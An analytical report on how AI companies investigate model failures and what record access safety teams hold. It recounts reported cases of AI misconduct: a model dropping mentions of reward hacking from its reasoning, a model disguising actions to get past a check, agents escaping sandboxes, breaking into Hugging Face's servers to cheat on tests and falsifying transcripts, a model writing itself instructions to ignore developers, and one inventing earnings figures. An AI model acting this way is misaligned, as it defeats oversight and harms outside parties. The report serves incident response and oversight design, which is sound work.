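Code history was less of a shortcut for Anthropic, where every change had gone through the normal process. From early March 2026, users complained that Claude Code, the company's tool for programmers, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, traces the complaints to three changes:

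| Change | Went live | Undone or fixed | How Anthropic found the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to cut delays | March 4 | April 7, after 34 days | Users said they preferred better answers |
| Deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions, with a bug | March 26 | April 10, after 15 days | Investigation that took over a week to find and confirm the cause |
| A prompt instruction to write less | April 16 | April 20, after 4 days | Tests that removed the prompt's lines to measure their effects |

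The complaints were hard to interpret because each change affected different users at different times. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it couldn't distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback.

The first change was easy to trace because Anthropic had made it deliberately and explained it in a message inside the product. The mistake was a misjudgement of what users wanted, so an investigator would not have found a bug or a missing approval.

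The second change was the hardest to trace. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that the model can refer to its reasons for earlier actions at each later step. To save money, engineers wanted the tool to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. Instead, a bug made it delete old reasoning at every step for the rest of the session. As Claude lost more of the record of why it had made its earlier choices, users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Anthropic believes the bug also made users reach their usage limits faster.

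This change had passed several human and automated code reviews, automated tests, and use by staff. Two unrelated experiments then made the bug hard to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers, and the other changed how the tool displayed Claude's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the version that customers had. An investigator in this position needs to know which experiments were running and for whom, as well as what the code contained.

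After finding the cause, Anthropic tested whether its models could have caught the bug in review. Claude Opus 4.7 found it when given all the relevant code repositories, while the older Opus 4.6 didn't. Anthropic doesn't report how Opus 4.7 did without the extra repositories, so we can't tell how much they helped. But the bug arose from how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming interface and the model's reasoning feature interacted, and someone who could read the code for only one of these might well have missed it. So a safety team should be able to read the code of the systems around a suspicious change.

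The third change was an instruction for Claude to keep text between its actions to 25 words or fewer, and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop in performance for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so the company withdrew the instruction. Engineers could find recent additions in the prompt's history, but they needed the tests to identify the harmful one.

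Anthropic says it was able to find and fix the problems thanks to users who sent feedback or posted examples it could reproduce. In its September 2025 postmortem it had described privacy controls as an obstacle, but it doesn't mention them as one this time. It promised to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code and to run a broad set of tests on every change to the tool's system prompt. It had also built software that makes prompt changes easier to review and audit, which a safety team could use too.

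LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticised Anthropic for taking seven weeks to explain the decline, and argued that developers need information during an incident rather than a detailed account weeks later. The criticism seems fair for the first change, since Anthropic knew it had lowered the default. The company couldn't have explained the cause of the second much before April 10, but it could have told users that it was investigating.

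### Google's misplaced penalty

AI models in training sometimes take shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly, such as rewriting a test so that faulty code passes. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The model could then avoid some of the penalty by no longer mentioning its shortcuts.

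More detail appears in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and wasn't part of any production model, so it didn't produce Argon itself. Over the course of training:

- Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent.
- Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%.
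- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% rise reflects the true number of shortcuts, then for every 100 the model took at the start, it took 126 at the end. The number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to about 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. This calculation is rough because the three figures measure different things, but it suggests that the model's reasoning was a badly misleading guide to its behavior.

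In the quoted passage, Google writes that "we analyzed an existing small training run" but doesn't say who noticed the misplaced penalty, how, or which team did the analysis. The figures imply that the analysts had the model's solutions and reasoning from different stages of training. They also had a comparable run from after Google "removed" the visibility of the model's thoughts, which presumably means the scoring system could no longer read them. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, and Google treats this as evidence that the penalty caused the decline in the first run.

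A complete code history would show that the scoring system received the model's reasoning along with its answer. A reviewer might easily have approved this, since penalising shortcuts sounds sensible. The code would not show how the model would respond, so someone had to compare what the model wrote with what it did to find out.

The error also affects how investigators should read product logs. If they searched the logs of a model trained this way for words about cheating, they might wrongly conclude that the model had largely stopped cheating. They should check what the company penalised in training before they rely on a model's reasoning as evidence, and they need access to the training history to do so.

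### Whether a safety team could have seen the history unaided

xAI and Anthropic refer to their investigators only as "we", and neither mentions a safety team. Anthropic's product engineers probably did most of the work there, since it consisted largely of testing versions of their own tool. Google's analysis appears in a safety report, so safety staff may well have taken part. These accounts leave open whether a safety team had to ask anyone for the records.

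In February 2025, xAI's safety staff could have read the offending line of the prompt as easily as any user, but they would have needed the code history to find out who wrote it and whether anyone had approved it. In May, the code history alone might have been useless, because whoever made the change had bypassed the review process. The staff would also have needed the logs of the system that supplied the live prompt.

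At Anthropic, a safety team with read access to the code and deployment records could have listed every change since early March without help. It would still have needed users' examples to narrow the list, and probably help from engineers who knew which experiments were running. At Google, a safety team would have needed the settings and stored outputs of a research run, which companies tend to guard more closely than product code.

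### Why code is easier to open than conversations

Product code and prompts contain little about users, and many engineers can already read them. A company can therefore usually let a safety team read them too without breaking a promise to customers or having to justify the access under the GDPR's rules on users' data.

The company still has to take precautions, because engineers sometimes leave passwords in code by mistake, and someone who can read an abuse filter's rules can learn how to avoid it. Managers could also misuse code history to monitor staff, and a German works council may want a say in how investigators analyse it. These risks don't seem to justify making a safety team request access afresh for every investigation of a product change. A standing read-only role, with a log of its use, would be enough.

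### The case for secret training code

Training code is different because it may contain the company's most valuable methods. A thief who learns how the company trains its models could use the methods to build later ones, whereas stolen weights provide only one model, which will soon be out of date. The thief might also sell the methods to a developer who takes fewer precautions. Methods are also easier to take than weights, because a company can watch for someone copying large files but can't stop a researcher from remembering an important idea and taking it to a competitor, even if the researcher saw the code only in a clean room.

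A company therefore has reasonable grounds for keeping training code even from most of its own staff. Each extra reader adds some risk, and most investigations of a changed prompt or filter don't require seeing the code. The training team could instead answer specific questions from investigators, such as whether the scoring rules changed between two versions of a model.

That arrangement works only if the investigators know what to ask and the training team knows the answer. In a case like Google's, the training team might sincerely reply that it had penalised shortcuts, without realising that the penalty also affected the model's reasoning. Someone independent would have to read the scoring code, or at least compare the model's reasoning with its solutions. Showing them only the changed lines might not be enough, because a fault can depend on how several systems interact, as it did in Claude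 Code.

The risk of theft justifies limiting access to a few people, but not excluding the safety team. A company could choose two or three safety researchers in advance, give them read-only access to the scoring rules, settings and surrounding code of any run under investigation, and log what they open. The researchers could tell the rest of the team that a penalty had applied to the wrong text without revealing how the company trains its models.

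## OpenAI's 2026 agent incidents and the investigations that followed

Google could study its misplaced penalty in a small, finished training run, but OpenAI had two harder cases in 2026. First, an internal model did things in everyday use that earlier tests had missed, and OpenAI paused it. Then AI agents escaped their isolated test environments, communicated without permission and broke into another company's servers to look for ways to cheat on a test. OpenAI let outsiders investigate that intrusion, and later fired two of the safety researchers who had worked on the case, along with a colleague.

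### The long-running model

According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on July 20, the company paused internal access to a model that had started getting around restrictions. OpenAI had built the model to work alone for very long periods, and it had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Internal use had been limited and monitored before the pause. After pausing access, OpenAI wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model further and added safeguards. It restored limited access several weeks before publishing the paper.

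The most useful records were trajectories, which show everything the model did in a session, in order. OpenAI also had the model's written reasoning and its comments to users. In one session, an automated check blocked the model, which then disguised its actions to get past the check and explained this openly in both its reasoning and its comments. An investigator with access only to a list of blocked actions would have seen one block and might have assumed that it had worked.

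OpenAI doesn't say who read these records or who ordered the pause. Its safety team may have done both, or may have heard about the problem from the model's developers.

It is now clearer who can pause a session. A monitoring system follows the whole session and can pause it and alert the user, who may let it continue after checking that the alarm was false. The user probably understands the task best, but also wants it finished. OpenAI doesn't mention anyone who reviews the user's decisions. A safety team should at least be able to see which sessions users resumed, and why.

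OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of past cases in which the model had misbehaved, which it could do only because it had kept enough records to reconstruct them. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI rated the ones they missed as low severity. In one of the missed actions, the model tried to stop every program it had permission to stop on a machine, and failed only because the command timed out. A safety team with access to the trajectories might have rated that attempt as more severe.

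### Early signs of the Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face hosts AI models and data sets for other developers. The agents that broke into its servers in July mostly ran on another internal research model, which OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May, almost two months before the break-in, an internal team saw instances of disallowed internet access and an agent using an unauthorised message board.

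On July 4, the agents' activity crashed a shared software service. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day. The security team fixed a flaw, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and OpenAI let the tests resume. The leaders of that response didn't know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating.

So at least one team had already seen part of the evidence. Giving that team more investigative access wouldn't have informed the response leaders, who needed somebody to tell them what the team had seen. OpenAI doesn't name the team or say whether it tried to report the problem, but concedes that some early signals should have triggered a response sooner.

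The rebuild also erased the message board. The security team had no reason to save messages it didn't know about, although a standing rule to copy a compromised system before wiping it would have preserved them. The agents set up a new board within days.

Hugging Face publicly reported a break-in on July 16. OpenAI's security alert came on July 19, and its investigators connected the agents to the break-in the next day. The company notified Hugging Face and disclosed its involvement on July 21.

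### OpenAI's own inquiry

OpenAI's staff then reviewed the agents' reasoning, actions and final outputs from both training and testing. They found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. They could not have established either fact from the logs of the week of the intrusion alone.

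OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the company brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

Before the incident, OpenAI used software to monitor the written reasoning of many of its models in training and internal use, but not in these tests. The company estimates that its current monitoring software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to improve the software's detection of this kind of behaviour.

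OpenAI is also strengthening its plan for AI safety incidents, with clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so a delay now stops the model instead of letting it continue. This gives responders the kind of authority that incident response charters provide. OpenAI's summary doesn't list the roles that can approve a restart, so it is unclear whether the safety team has any say.

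### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI also asked METR to investigate. METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own account. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. METR accepted no payment, but it used about $400,000 in free credits to run OpenAI's models.

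The two organisations agreed that METR would try to answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI had requested the last question.

The agreement excluded OpenAI's investigation process, safeguards and planned fixes. It also excluded earlier incidents in training and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. METR therefore had no mandate to examine why the warning signs from late May never reached the leaders of the July response. Only OpenAI has given a public account of that failure, and it says its review is continuing.

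METR couldn't access OpenAI's systems directly, so it asked for data and OpenAI's staff collected it. The main records were a copy of the message board and transcripts that each contained one agent's reasoning and actions.

| Visit | Transcripts | Message board entries | What METR could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, then about 200 more | About 150,000, then 1.2 million | Little with confidence, because it didn't know what was missing |
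| August 5–6 | About 285 | 1.2 million | The transcripts covered only a minority of the relevant activity |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 in total | 1.2 million | The transcripts covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board |

After the first visit, METR sent OpenAI a detailed request for more data. It offered to go ahead without the data if it could describe the gaps, and OpenAI accepted because collecting everything would have taken substantial extra time. The arrangement would have left METR with an incomplete picture, although OpenAI had not quite refused the request.

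METR then measured how incomplete its data was by picking messages from the board at random and searching the transcripts for the agents that had written them. It could trace only three of 15 messages related to the attack. OpenAI searched again and found six, then ran a larger test and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. The company invited METR back and agreed to most of a revised request.

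Internal safety teams could copy this method. If a product team hands over a selection of logs, investigators can compare it with a second set of records, such as user complaints or billing data, and see how many known events are missing. They can do this without accusing anyone of hiding evidence. METR noticed no sign that OpenAI had redacted the transcripts. OpenAI had picked the first batch by searching for signs of the break-in, which was a sensible way to begin but missed most of the relevant activity.

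The extra transcripts changed METR's findings. On its third visit, METR found that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts to show different commands from the ones they ran. It found at least 96 such cases, all small experiments that were easy to spot. It also found many attempts to edit or delete older entries. None seemed to succeed, though METR couldn't rule out that some had. A company that investigates its own agents therefore needs a copy of the logs that the agents can't access.

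### Interviews, missing evidence and redactions

METR spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. It found them forthcoming and doesn't report that anyone refused to talk. However, it had asked to speak with people who were investigating the incident. This was a good way to learn how they had assembled the data, but METR doesn't describe any interviews with the team that saw the signs in May.

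One OpenAI researcher helped METR check almost 19 million other files that came from the service hosting the board but weren't in METR's data set. Other OpenAI researchers were scanning transcripts for severe deception and had found nothing notable by then. METR doesn't say which of these researchers belonged to a safety team, or whether they could open the records themselves or had to ask another team. METR's work therefore shows what OpenAI was willing to give outsiders, but not how much access its own safety staff had.

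Some evidence remained out of reach:

- **The main model.** METR couldn't run it. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a reasonable precaution, but it prevented them from testing an explanation by running the model again.
- **Exact times.** The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the time of each action with the time and computing power available, so METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times that the company supplied.
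- **The sudden stop on July 12.** A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. METR suspected that some outside process had killed them but couldn't identify it. Someone with direct access to the records of OpenAI's computing clusters might have found out quickly.
- **Changes to the board.** OpenAI copied the message board on July 20. By then, agents had gained enough control of its systems to edit or delete messages. METR thought it unlikely that they had materially altered the board, but its agreement with OpenAI didn't cover the days when they could have done so most easily.

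METR also had too much material to read. Most transcripts were extremely long, so it relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the incident. These agents made errors that METR missed for some time, and they sometimes described malicious behaviour too charitably. METR didn't catch the model lying, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed a lie. Internal safety teams will have the same difficulty as their companies run more agents. They may need permission to use a different model for the analysis, and enough computing power to repeat it.

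METR could freely describe the scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 direct quotations, and METR paraphrased others. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from what METR notes in the text. Such a statement is a good compromise because it lets readers judge how much the redactions matter without revealing any secrets.

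METR also knew that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in again. It acknowledges that this pressure affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. Internal staff face a stronger version of the same pressure, because the company they write about can fire them.

### OpenAI fires three safety researchers

On October 1, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. They were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak was METR's technical point of contact. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

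On October 9, OpenAI said publicly that it had parted ways with the three researchers after "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). OpenAI called their conduct a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". An Associated Press story, ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), also reports OpenAI saying that its work depends on a high degree of trust.

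Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) gives more of OpenAI's side, drawing on reporting by TechCrunch and CNBC. A spokesperson described a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group. In an internal memo, a research leader praised the three researchers' contributions to safety and denied that the company had retaliated against them, writing, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI didn't directly answer TechCrunch's questions about which policies the researchers had broken. When it spoke to Fortune, it didn't link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

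**The researchers' account.** On October 8, the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They denied having leaked to The Information, a technology news outlet, which had reported that OpenAI's newest models might be harder to monitor. They also denied dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They described the Hugging Face incident as unprecedented and wrote that the company's internal policies "were being developed in real time". Each also gave an individual explanation:

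- **Korbak** said that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him. He said OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to the letter, he believed that he was following OpenAI's policies and norms.
- **Balesni** had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. The letter says that board members and executives supported this work, that he checked in with his managers throughout, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.
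- **Wang** said that OpenAI told her the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she later asked the IT department to remove it, which it didn't do. When she opened a sensitive email by mistake, she told the executive "within minutes".

In the letter, the researchers also asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and let safety staff keep talking openly with outside experts. According to the memo, OpenAI agrees with these recommendations. Both sides say they support working with outsiders, but they disagree about how these three people did it.

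### What the dispute leaves open

The public record doesn't show whether the three broke OpenAI's policies, and OpenAI hasn't identified the information it says they mishandled. On October 11, Bot Mutiny noted that its sources reported no outside review of either side's account. The decisive evidence would be the written policies in force that summer, the messages to METR and others, any approvals from managers, and the access logs for the executive's mailbox. OpenAI probably has all of these, but it may have legal reasons not to publish details about former employees, so its silence is weak evidence against it.

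OpenAI has given one explanation for all three cases, but the cases differ, and it could be right about one person and wrong about another. Korbak's case involves conversations with an investigator whom OpenAI had invited, Balesni's involves work with other companies, and Wang's involves a mailbox.

The timing also leaves open whether the firings were retaliation, because it would also fit an internal investigation that began after METR's report and took a few weeks. The report came out in late August. In September, all three researchers posted on X, either to call for AI companies to slow down or to raise safety concerns. OpenAI fired them around the end of that month.

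The letter's warning that colleagues are now afraid to speak is plausible, but the public can't measure that fear. Some fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three, because employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't tell which of their own conversations are safe. OpenAI could reduce this uncertainty by publishing the rules it applied, without describing anyone's conduct.

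### Outside assessors after the dismissals

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. OpenAI has not ended its work with METR. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on November 16, names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the four organisations that will assess its safety work from inside the company.

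People disagree about whether the access is too narrow. On September 12, chief executive Sam Altman pledged to give embedded evaluators the same level of access as employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the pilot doesn't meet that pledge. Many safety researchers agree, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a long visit, six weeks on site, but one limited to reviewing the company's alignment tests. There is no evidence that the dismissals caused these limits. OpenAI was already setting terms for outsiders before the news broke, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (September 22, 2026). One of those terms gives the company time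 to fix problems before assessors publish them.

OpenAI's protocols for the pilot have sections on discussions with employees, resolving disputes and publication. Clear rules on discussions would matter as much to OpenAI's staff as to the assessors, since an employee in Korbak's position needs to know what they may say.

### Permission to read and permission to share

Investigative access doesn't include permission to tell anyone else what the records contain. Software can block access to a file, but it can't stop someone who has read the file from describing it to others. Companies therefore have to control sharing mostly through written rules and employees' judgement.

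METR's visits show how complicated those rules can become in a single investigation. METR could read over a thousand unredacted transcripts in OpenAI's offices. It continued its first draft elsewhere only after OpenAI had sent the document to METR's outside accounts. It could publish some passages only as paraphrases, and some subjects were out of scope. If METR had asked an OpenAI researcher why nobody acted on the signs in late May, the researcher might have known the answer from records they were allowed to read and still not had the authority to share it.

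This may also explain how OpenAI can call its policies clear while the researchers say the company was still developing them. A general rule against disclosing confidential information can be clear even if nobody has decided how it applies to an invited investigator who asks an unexpected question.

Removing sensitive details, as Balesni says he did, lowers the risk but doesn't eliminate the uncertainty, because the person removing them has to decide what counts as sensitive and the company may disagree later. A manager's approval helps only if the manager has authority to give it. A charter should therefore name the people who can approve sharing and require their approval in writing.

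If Wang's account is accurate, the company could have avoided the problem by removing her permission to read the mailbox when she asked, or by setting it to expire once she had finished recruiting.

In May and June, information about OpenAI's agents didn't reach the people who needed it. By October, the company was dismissing people for what it regarded as mishandling information. Stricter confidentiality could make the earlier problem worse, because an employee who is unsure of the rules may hesitate to tell another team about a strange log entry.

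Separate rules for sharing information inside and outside the company would help. Safety staff should have a duty to report signs of a serious failure to whoever leads incident response, without first asking permission. For outside investigations, the company should give the same written list of agreed subjects to the investigators and to every employee who will speak to them. Employees could then answer freely on those subjects, hand over files through a logged channel, and pass other questions to a named person who must respond by a deadline. Investigators should be free to publish that a question went unanswered.

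These rules have drawbacks. An employee who speaks freely may accidentally reveal a valuable training method, and the company can't undo the disclosure. It could send a lawyer to every interview, but people would probably say less. The named person could also use the deadline to stall. But the document would at least give employees who follow it a defence, and make it easier for an employer to explain why it dismissed someone who ignored it.

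SB 53 protects staff who report dangers, but that protection probably doesn't extend to conversations with an invited evaluator such as METR. A researcher who tells METR too much would therefore have to rely mainly on the company's own promises for protection.

In the day-38 example, the company might invite an outside evaluator to study the toxic gas answers. Its safety team could already read the 40 flagged conversations, but the users never agreed to share them with another organisation. The team could remove names and other personal details from the questions and let the evaluator try them on the old and new models in the company's offices. The evaluator might then ask whether anyone had seen a warning before release. The safety team would know about the test result missing from the release summary, but the company's lawyers would be investigating the product manager over it, so the lawyers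 should decide in advance, and in writing, who may answer.

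## What AI companies disclose about their safety teams' access

OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired disagree about rules that outsiders mostly can't read. But AI companies do publish long documents about how they manage severe risks. A safety researcher choosing an employer might look there to find out which internal body may read which records, who approves the access, whether staff must cooperate, what happens if they refuse, and who checks the investigators.

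The table draws on two OpenAI documents, the *Frontier Governance Framework* from May 2026 and the *Raising Concerns Policy* from January. It also draws on the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8, and on the web page where Anthropic (2026) logs changes to that policy.

"Not disclosed" means that neither of the company's two documents covers the point. The company may still have a rule in a handbook, a contract or an internal charter. The comparison omits board committees' charters, Anthropic's public-offering filings, and the frameworks of Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. These count as "not checked", so their absence is not evidence about what they contain.

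| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Which internal body may read which records? | Response teams investigate safety incidents, and misconduct investigators gather documents. Which records they may open: not disclosed | At least 200 employees receive the full text of each risk report. Who may open the records behind it: not disclosed |
| Who approves access? | More than one person, for unreleased model weights. Other records: not disclosed | Another employee, for model weights, under plans from 2024. Other records: not disclosed |
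| Must staff cooperate? | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| What happens if they refuse? | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Who checks the investigators? | The company rules out conflicts of interest before it assigns a misconduct case. Safety incidents: not disclosed | The board gets quarterly updates on reported breaches, and an outside party reviews procedures about once a year |

### Reading the findings and reading the records

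Anthropic specifies who may read its risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Each report assesses the dangers of Anthropic's models and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify them. The public version omits some sensitive details. At least 200 employees must receive the full text, and all staff with ordinary clearance get a version with minimal redactions.

Until July 2026, everyone with ordinary clearance was entitled to the full text. Anthropic narrowed the rule because some information might be important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to share so widely, especially as the company grew. Anthropic doesn't explain in the policy how it picks the 200 people. Safety staff are obvious candidates, but they have no stated right to be included.

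Even the full text contains only what its authors chose to include. A reader can spot a weak argument in it but would need test results or logs to find out whether the authors overlooked something. METR had this problem with its first transcripts at OpenAI.

Staff can still influence the report. Anthropic's experts draft it, and the company asks their colleagues to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate. They send the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. A safety researcher who thinks the evidence is too weak can reach the directors with that objection, as long as the executives pass on the feedback in full.

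OpenAI's framework is closer to an incident response charter. Its plan for AI safety incidents has a broad scope, so a harmful update could well qualify even if no attacker was involved. Reports can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Response teams determine the root cause, scope and impact. This requires records, but OpenAI doesn't disclose which ones the teams may open or whether the teams include safety staff.

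OpenAI also has a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company, which oversees its *Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 document on severe risks, and recommends safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend approving a deployment, or request further evaluation or stronger protections, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. The power to request further evaluation is useful because it produces new evidence, but it doesn't help much in finding out what a model did last month, which requires existing records.

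eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework and had paused its largest planned training run of one kind while it strengthened its safeguards. The new version would be a good place to describe the group's access to records.

### Approval, and checks on the investigators

At OpenAI, more than one person must approve access to unreleased model weights, and the company keeps a detailed log. Anthropic's plans from October 2024, which it called non-binding, would require anyone who wanted access to the weights to give a reason and get an employee's approval, and the access would be temporary. Both companies wrote these rules to prevent theft. They don't reveal who would approve a request for product logs or old test results, which an investigator is likely to need more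 often.

The 2024 plans also included role-specific permissions for sensitive material such as training techniques. A company with such a system could define a role for safety investigators with little extra work, but Anthropic doesn't mention one.

Anthropic staff who suspect a breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy can report it to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the report is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly but doesn't disclose who investigates. It also promises to document its findings and include even unsubstantiated reports in its quarterly updates to the board.

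The annual outside review checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, not whether it reached the right conclusions. The reviewer could confirm that somebody had investigated a report without asking whether that person had read the relevant logs.

OpenAI's misconduct investigators discuss their findings with departments such as human resources and then report to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome and any discipline. OpenAI doesn't explain in the policy how it chooses that manager, which matters if the manager's own team is under investigation. OpenAI may also notify its audit committee, depending on how serious the allegations are.

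None of the four documents mentions a ban on using an investigator's access to find leakers, or a separate log of investigators' searches. Both companies describe monitoring staff in general for suspicious activity, which might catch an investigator who opened a reporter's account. The monitoring might also miss this, because investigators often have good reasons to open unusual records.

### Why the rows on cooperation are blank

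The gaps on cooperation and refusal are the least surprising, because companies normally put such duties in handbooks and employment contracts, which they seldom publish. OpenAI does promise to protect people who take part in an investigation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* promises to protect people who report a breach but doesn't mention witnesses.

The 2024 version of OpenAI's policy asked staff who raised a concern "not [to] conduct your own review or investigation", because doing so might compromise the company's own. The 2026 version no longer includes this request. The reason for it was understandable, since an amateur investigator can warn a suspect or damage evidence. But safety researchers investigate problems as part of their job, and the request might have made them stop as soon as they reported one.

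Under the 2026 policy, OpenAI reviews a safety concern to determine whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with sufficient information. Such a review could catch a launch that the proper committee never considered. It is less suited to finding out why a model misbehaved, because the reviewers may be satisfied once they know that the right executive is handling the problem.

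Since September, OpenAI has had another route for problems with its models' behaviour. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that any employee may flag a suspected case of misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions, for review by the safety and alignment teams. The company then puts the case on one of three tracks:

- It reports a case that is ready for disclosure within six business days.
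- It reports a case that needs a minor investigation within 12 business days.
- It takes longer over larger investigations, which generally involve complex cases and third parties.

Security or legal obligations can delay the details. An employee who wants a case disclosed and is overruled can take it to senior leadership.

This is a rare public statement that safety staff, rather than compliance or product staff, review a certain kind of failure. The deadlines should also help safety staff get records, because a log owner who delays for a week could make the company miss a publicly announced date. The route to senior leadership is less reassuring, since senior leaders may be the people who overruled the employee.

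The six cases published with the new procedure give some idea of what the reviewers needed to see. In one, an unreleased model wrote summaries for itself that included instructions to ignore its developers' messages, and OpenAI identified 27 such summaries. In another, a model searched public code for other people's passwords to online services, then made up earnings figures when it couldn't get the real ones. An investigator who could see only the final answers would have missed the summaries and might have believed the earnings figures.

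The cases also show the value of keeping records long-term. Fried and Sabin date the earliest case to October. OpenAI had observed the behaviour within the past six months, according to its *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on September 16. If both dates are right, OpenAI noticed the October case at least four months after it happened, by which time a 30-day retention period would have destroyed the evidence.

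### Logs of internal use

Anthropic plans to collect logs of all critical AI development in one place and use AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by staff or models, and training that departs from the principles it has published for its models. It calls this state "eyes on everything" and lists the plan among its measures for AI that can automate research. The company distinguishes the goals on its safety roadmap from hard commitments.

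With a central archive, investigators wouldn't have to work out which team held a record, and a busy product manager couldn't hold up their requests. But the policy doesn't disclose who could read the archive. The archive would also make it easy to find out which employee had spoken to a reporter, so Anthropic should set limits on searches for particular people before building it.

OpenAI already has software read much of its internal traffic. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers that come before any human response: first probes that look for warning signs in a model's internal calculations, then a reviewing model, an investigative AI agent and an automated investigation. Human responders therefore depend heavily on what the software passes on, much as trust-and-safety reviewers do.

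An earlier monitor, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 model, escalated about 1,000 conversations for human review, many of them deliberate tests by staff, according to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*. It flagged every interaction that employees had reported, and others that would probably have gone unnoticed. This is encouraging, but employees can report only what they see, so matching their reports is a fairly weak test. To find out what the monitor misses, safety staff would need to read a random sample of sessions it didn't flag. OpenAI's October publication includes audits of current internal traffic, which could serve this purpose.

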